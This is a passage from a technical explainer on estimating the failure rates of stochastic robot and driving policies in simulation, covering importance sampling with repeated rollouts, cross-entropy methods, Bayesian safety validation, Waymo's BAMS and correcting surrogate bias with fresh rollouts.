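With a deterministic simulator, p(x) is 0 or 1, and the rule samples only failing scenarios. Every rollout then fails with the same weight, P, so the variance is zero. Nobody can do this in practice, since it requires knowing P beforehand. With a stochastic policy, the square root keeps many rollouts in scenarios that usually pass. In the running example, the best split is 72% of rollouts in the reliable group, 21% in the middle group and 7% in the worst. This cuts the variance of one weighted outcome by about half, from 0.0323 to 0.0160, and the standard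 error for 2,000 rollouts is 0.28 percentage points.

Sampling in proportion to f(x) p(x), the rate at which each scenario causes failures in deployment, does not reduce the variance below that of plain random sampling. Substituting it into the formula gives P − P², exactly the same variance. This sampling produces more failures in scenarios where the policy often fails, but the large weights on the few failures found elsewhere offset the gain.

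### Adding repeats

Choe, Byon and Chen derived a version with repeats in 2015. Cao and Choe (2018), in *Cross-Entropy Based Importance Sampling for Stochastic Simulation Models*, set it out as follows. The tester draws m scenarios and runs scenario i Nᵢ times, with n rollouts in total. The estimate averages the observed failure rates kᵢ/Nᵢ, each multiplied by its weight:

P̂ = (1/m) Σ (kᵢ/Nᵢ) f(xᵢ)/g(xᵢ)

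The best sampling density and allocation are

g(x) ∝ f(x) √( p(x)(1 − p(x))/n + p(x)² )

Nᵢ ∝ √( n(1 − pᵢ) / (1 + (n − 1)pᵢ) )

When n is large, g(x) is close to f(x) p(x), and Nᵢ is close to proportional to √((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ). The formulas therefore pick a risky scenario more often than an equally likely safe one, but run it fewer times. In the running example, with 2,000 rollouts on 180 scenarios, they give about 52 scenarios from the reliable group with 30 rollouts each, 80 from the middle group with five each, and 48 from the worst group with one each.

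That allocation is slightly better than one rollout per scenario if the tester knows every p(x), but much worse if the tester is wrong about some of them. In the last column of the table, the tester mistakes a fifth of the scenarios that fail 30% of the time for ones that fail 1% of the time.

| Design, 2,000 rollouts | Standard error, p(x) known | Standard error, some p(x) wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Random scenarios, one rollout each | 0.40 points | 0.40 points |
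| Random scenarios, ten rollouts each | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Importance sampling, one rollout each | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Importance sampling with repeats, about 180 scenarios | 0.27 | 0.47 |

Misjudged scenarios make the estimate unreliable because the design samples them rarely and gives them large weights, and repeating them doesn't fix this. One rollout per scenario is safer unless setting up a new scenario takes much more effort than repeating one.

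Cao and Choe also found in experiments that repeats make little difference when p(x) is known. On a test problem with a 1% failure rate, the standard error of the ideal method stayed between 0.0229 and 0.0237 points as they varied the number of distinct scenarios from 10% to 90% of the number of rollouts.

### Learning where to sample

Since p(x) is unknown, the tester has to estimate the sampling density from earlier rollouts. Chen and Choe do this in two stages. The tester uses part of the budget on a broad first sample, fits a regression that predicts the failure rate, and draws the remaining scenarios from a density based on those predictions. The final estimate combines both stages.

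The first stage has to be large enough to fit the regression but small enough to leave rollouts for the second. If the regression has the right form, the best first-stage size grows like n^(2/3), where n is the total number of rollouts, so a budget eight times as large needs a first stage four times as large. A regression with no fixed form needs a larger share of the budget for the first stage, and that share grows with the number of scenario parameters. The theory gives these growth rates but not the constants, so a tester can't use it to work out how many of 2,000 rollouts to put in the first stage.

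Cao and Choe avoid fitting a surrogate. Their cross-entropy method adjusts a mixture of normal distributions until it is as close as possible to the best density:

1. Draw scenarios from a broad starting density and run each one once.
2. Estimate each scenario's failure rate from its own rollouts, and use it in the formula for g(x) to score the scenario.
3. Fit the mixture to the scenarios, giving more influence to those with high scores and large weights. A penalty for each extra parameter limits the number of components.
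4. Draw the next batch from the mixture, allocate repeats, and return to step 2 with all the data so far.

They use the scenario weights to decide how many times to repeat each scenario. Once the sampling density is close to optimal, a scenario's weight is roughly P/p(x), so its failure rate can be estimated from its weight. They set Nᵢ ∝ √(weightᵢ − P̂), with at least one rollout per scenario.

A scenario that passes all its rollouts scores zero in step 2, so it doesn't affect the fit. In the running example, a first batch of 500 random scenarios would give about 17 failures to fit, while even a single normal distribution over ten scenario parameters has 65 numbers to estimate. If the first batch contains no failures, there is nothing to fit. The usual remedy is to start with an easier failure threshold and tighten it, which requires a safety margin.

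Cao and Choe measured the savings by comparing each method's rollouts with the number that plain random sampling would need for the same standard error. In a test with one input, the cross-entropy method needed 20% as many at a failure rate of 1%, and 0.35% as many at a rate of 0.01%. A method with a well-chosen surrogate needed 11% and 0.01%. Two kinds of problem defeated the cross-entropy method:

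- When the input distribution had heavy tails, with extreme scenarios relatively common, it needed about three to five times as many rollouts as plain sampling. A normal mixture thins out too quickly in the tails, so the few scenarios drawn there carry huge weights.
- With four inputs and very noisy outcomes, it needed 19 times as many. Even the ideal density saved nothing there, because the noise left too little difference in failure rates between scenarios.

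A wind turbine simulator gave better results. It draws more than eight million random numbers per run to generate the wind, but the tester controls only one input, the average wind speed. Cao and Choe report that their method used 4.9% of the runs that plain sampling would need for one type of bending load on the blade, and 37% for another. Counting the 600 runs of the first batch, which both percentages leave out, raises them to about 8% and 48%. A robot scenario with ten parameters will probably behave more like the four-input test than like the turbine.

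### Rates calculated from a surrogate

A tester who fitted a surrogate during the search can estimate the failure rate without further rollouts by averaging the surrogate's predictions over f(x). The estimate's accuracy depends on the surrogate's noise model.

Bayesian safety validation, the method that Moss and colleagues used on the runway detector, has one estimator for deterministic systems and another for stochastic ones. In both cases, a Gaussian process predicts the failure probability, and each round adds three runs. One tests a likely scenario where the prediction is uncertain, one refines the predicted boundary between passing and failing, and one samples the predicted failure region.

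For a deterministic system, the method lays a fine grid over the scenarios, counts every point with a predicted failure probability of at least 0.5 as a failure, and adds up the shares of deployment those points represent. On three two-parameter test problems with known answers, 999 runs gave average errors of 0.7%, 0.7% and 0.1% of the true rate. Spreading the same number of runs evenly or at random gave errors of 17% to 58% on the first two problems, but an even grid reached 0.3% on the third.

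The 0.5 cut-off would be a serious mistake for a stochastic policy. Even if the surrogate knew every failure probability in the running example exactly, it would count only the scenarios that fail 90% of the time and report a rate of 1% instead of 3.34%. For stochastic systems, Moss and colleagues therefore return to the actual outcomes and use

P̂ = Σ wᵢ yᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where wᵢ = f(xᵢ)/g(xᵢ). Dividing by the sum of the weights means that the densities need not be scaled to add up to 1, at the price of a small bias that vanishes as the sample grows. The three rules need some care here, because the third never draws outside the predicted failure region. A tester should calculate each weight from the average of the three densities. Using each rule's own density could overstate a rare failure rate by up to half.

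They tried the stochastic version on a simulated agent that must find its position on a line and stop near the origin. In the harder test, the agent failed if it never stopped, which happened in 0.041% of 100,000 plain runs. The search produced failures in about 9% of its runs and gave a steadier estimate from fewer runs. In the easier test, where 15% of plain runs failed, the search was only about as accurate as plain sampling. The scenario had a single parameter, the starting position, so both results are weak evidence about harder search spaces.

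Pires and colleagues build the noise into the surrogate itself. Their stochastic emulator, described in the section on surrogates, predicts p(x) directly from single rollouts, and its average over f(x) is the failure rate. To choose new runs, they fit the emulator, draw 100 plausible sets of coefficients, and score each scenario by

f(x) × variance of the predicted p(x) across the 100 sets

This is highest where the failure probability is uncertain and the scenario is common. On their strength-and-load test, where the true failure rate is 0.315%, 100 runs gave a median estimate of 0.309%, with a spread of 17% across 15 repetitions. With 1,000 runs, the spread was 3.7%, compared with 26% for the evenly spread runs described earlier.

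Their simulated epidemic shows that a precise surrogate can still be wrong. The surrogate's estimate was too low at every budget, by about 25% after 250 runs and by 8% after 2,000, when the 15 repetitions differed by only 4.5%. Repeating the analysis would not have revealed the error because the repetitions were wrong in the same direction.

### Summarising the noise before modelling it

In *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling*, Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues (2024) at the self-driving company Waymo apply their method, BAMS, to 44,911 recorded driving segments, each with 32 simulated rollouts. For each segment, they calculate the shortest time to collision in each rollout and take the 25th percentile of the 32 values. They count the segment as a near-accident if that percentile is below a threshold that 1% of segments fall under. Because each segment then has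 one fixed number, an ordinary Gaussian process can model these numbers without a noise term.

BAMS limits its search to the equivalent of 50 full evaluations. It can also run a partial evaluation with five of the 32 rollouts, which counts as 5/32 of a full one. Importance sampling then draws 2,245 segments, favouring those that the surrogate rates as risky. Because the final estimate uses real results and known weights, it is correct on average even if the surrogate is biased. The sample contained 51% of all near-accident segments, compared with 5% for a random baseline.

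Sinha and colleagues also report a variance about 15 times smaller than the baseline's. This overstates the gain over plain random sampling, because their baseline used random scores as sampling probabilities, which adds noise. The relative variance (the variance divided by the squared rate) was 0.0085 for BAMS and 0.135 for the baseline. Drawing 2,245 segments with equal probability would give about 0.044, about five times the BAMS value.

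Their rate also differs from P because it is the share of segments in which at least a quarter of rollouts come close to an accident. In the running example, the equivalent rate would be 6%, since both of the riskier groups qualify, while only 3.34% of rollouts fail. Their sampling formula is also a poor fit for single pass-or-fail rollouts. They sample in proportion to the predicted probability raised to the power 2.5, which suits an outcome that is fixed for each segment. For single pass-or-fail rollouts, the best power is 0.5, and using 2.5 in the running example would make the variance about 300 times that of plain sampling. BAMS also needs a numerical margin, so it can't use results that are only pass or fail.

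### Correcting the surrogate with fresh random rollouts

Booth and Renganathan point out that a surrogate's bias carries over to a failure rate calculated from it. For their deterministic simulators, they use the last part of the budget to run the simulator on the sampled scenarios where the surrogate's classification is most uncertain. With a stochastic policy, one run isn't enough to classify a scenario, and checking only the uncertain scenarios doesn't correct those that the surrogate misclassifies with high confidence.

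Suppose the surrogate predicts a 10% failure rate for the scenarios that really fail 30% of the time, and is right about the others. Its rate is 2.34% instead of 3.34%, and averaging more predictions will never close the gap. To correct it, the tester draws n new scenarios at random from f(x), runs each one once, and adds the average error:

P̂ = average of the predicted p(x) over f(x) + (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − predicted p(xᵢ))

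The second term averages +1 point, which removes the bias, and this correction works regardless of the surrogate's errors. Each yᵢ is only a pass or a fail, but the noise in these outcomes averages out. The surrogate must not have been trained on the new rollouts, or its errors would look too small.

With 500 fresh rollouts, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 0.67 points, compared with 0.80 for counting failures in the same 500, so the surrogate helps even though it is wrong. A perfect surrogate would lower the standard error only to 0.64, because the randomness within each scenario remains. The tester can also check the surrogate for bias by comparing the correction with its standard error. Here the correction of 1 point is only about 1.5 standard errors, so 500 rollouts would often fail to show the bias clearly, although they would still remove it on average.

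### Scenarios that the distribution leaves out

All of these estimates depend on f(x). Moss and colleagues stress that their runway figure depends largely on the assumed distribution of approach angles and distances, and suggest learning it from recorded flights. In the running example, if the scenarios that fail 30% of the time made up 10% of deployment instead of 5%, and the reliable group shrank by the same amount, the rate would rise from 3.34% to 4.79%. A tester who kept the outcomes and the sampling probabilities can recalculate the rate for a new f(x) without new rollouts, if the old sampling reached every scenario in it.

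Reweighting can't account for scenarios that the tester never described. If every cup in the simulator is opaque, the estimated failure rate doesn't cover glass ones, however many rollouts the tester runs. Suppose the tester believes that 2% of deployment falls outside the modelled scenarios. The policy could fail none or all of those, so the overall failure rate lies between 3.27% and 5.27%, before accounting for sampling error. The 2% is a guess, but logs from early deployment can improve it by showing how often the robot meets something that the scenario parameters can't describe.

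The simulator can also be wrong about scenarios it includes. Moss and colleagues propose flying a representative set of the simulated approaches that are safe to attempt and comparing the results. For a robot arm, the correction formula serves the same purpose if the fresh rollouts are run on the real arm. A few dozen real rollouts give a standard error of several percentage points, which is small enough to detect a badly wrong simulator but too large to confirm a failure rate of 3%.
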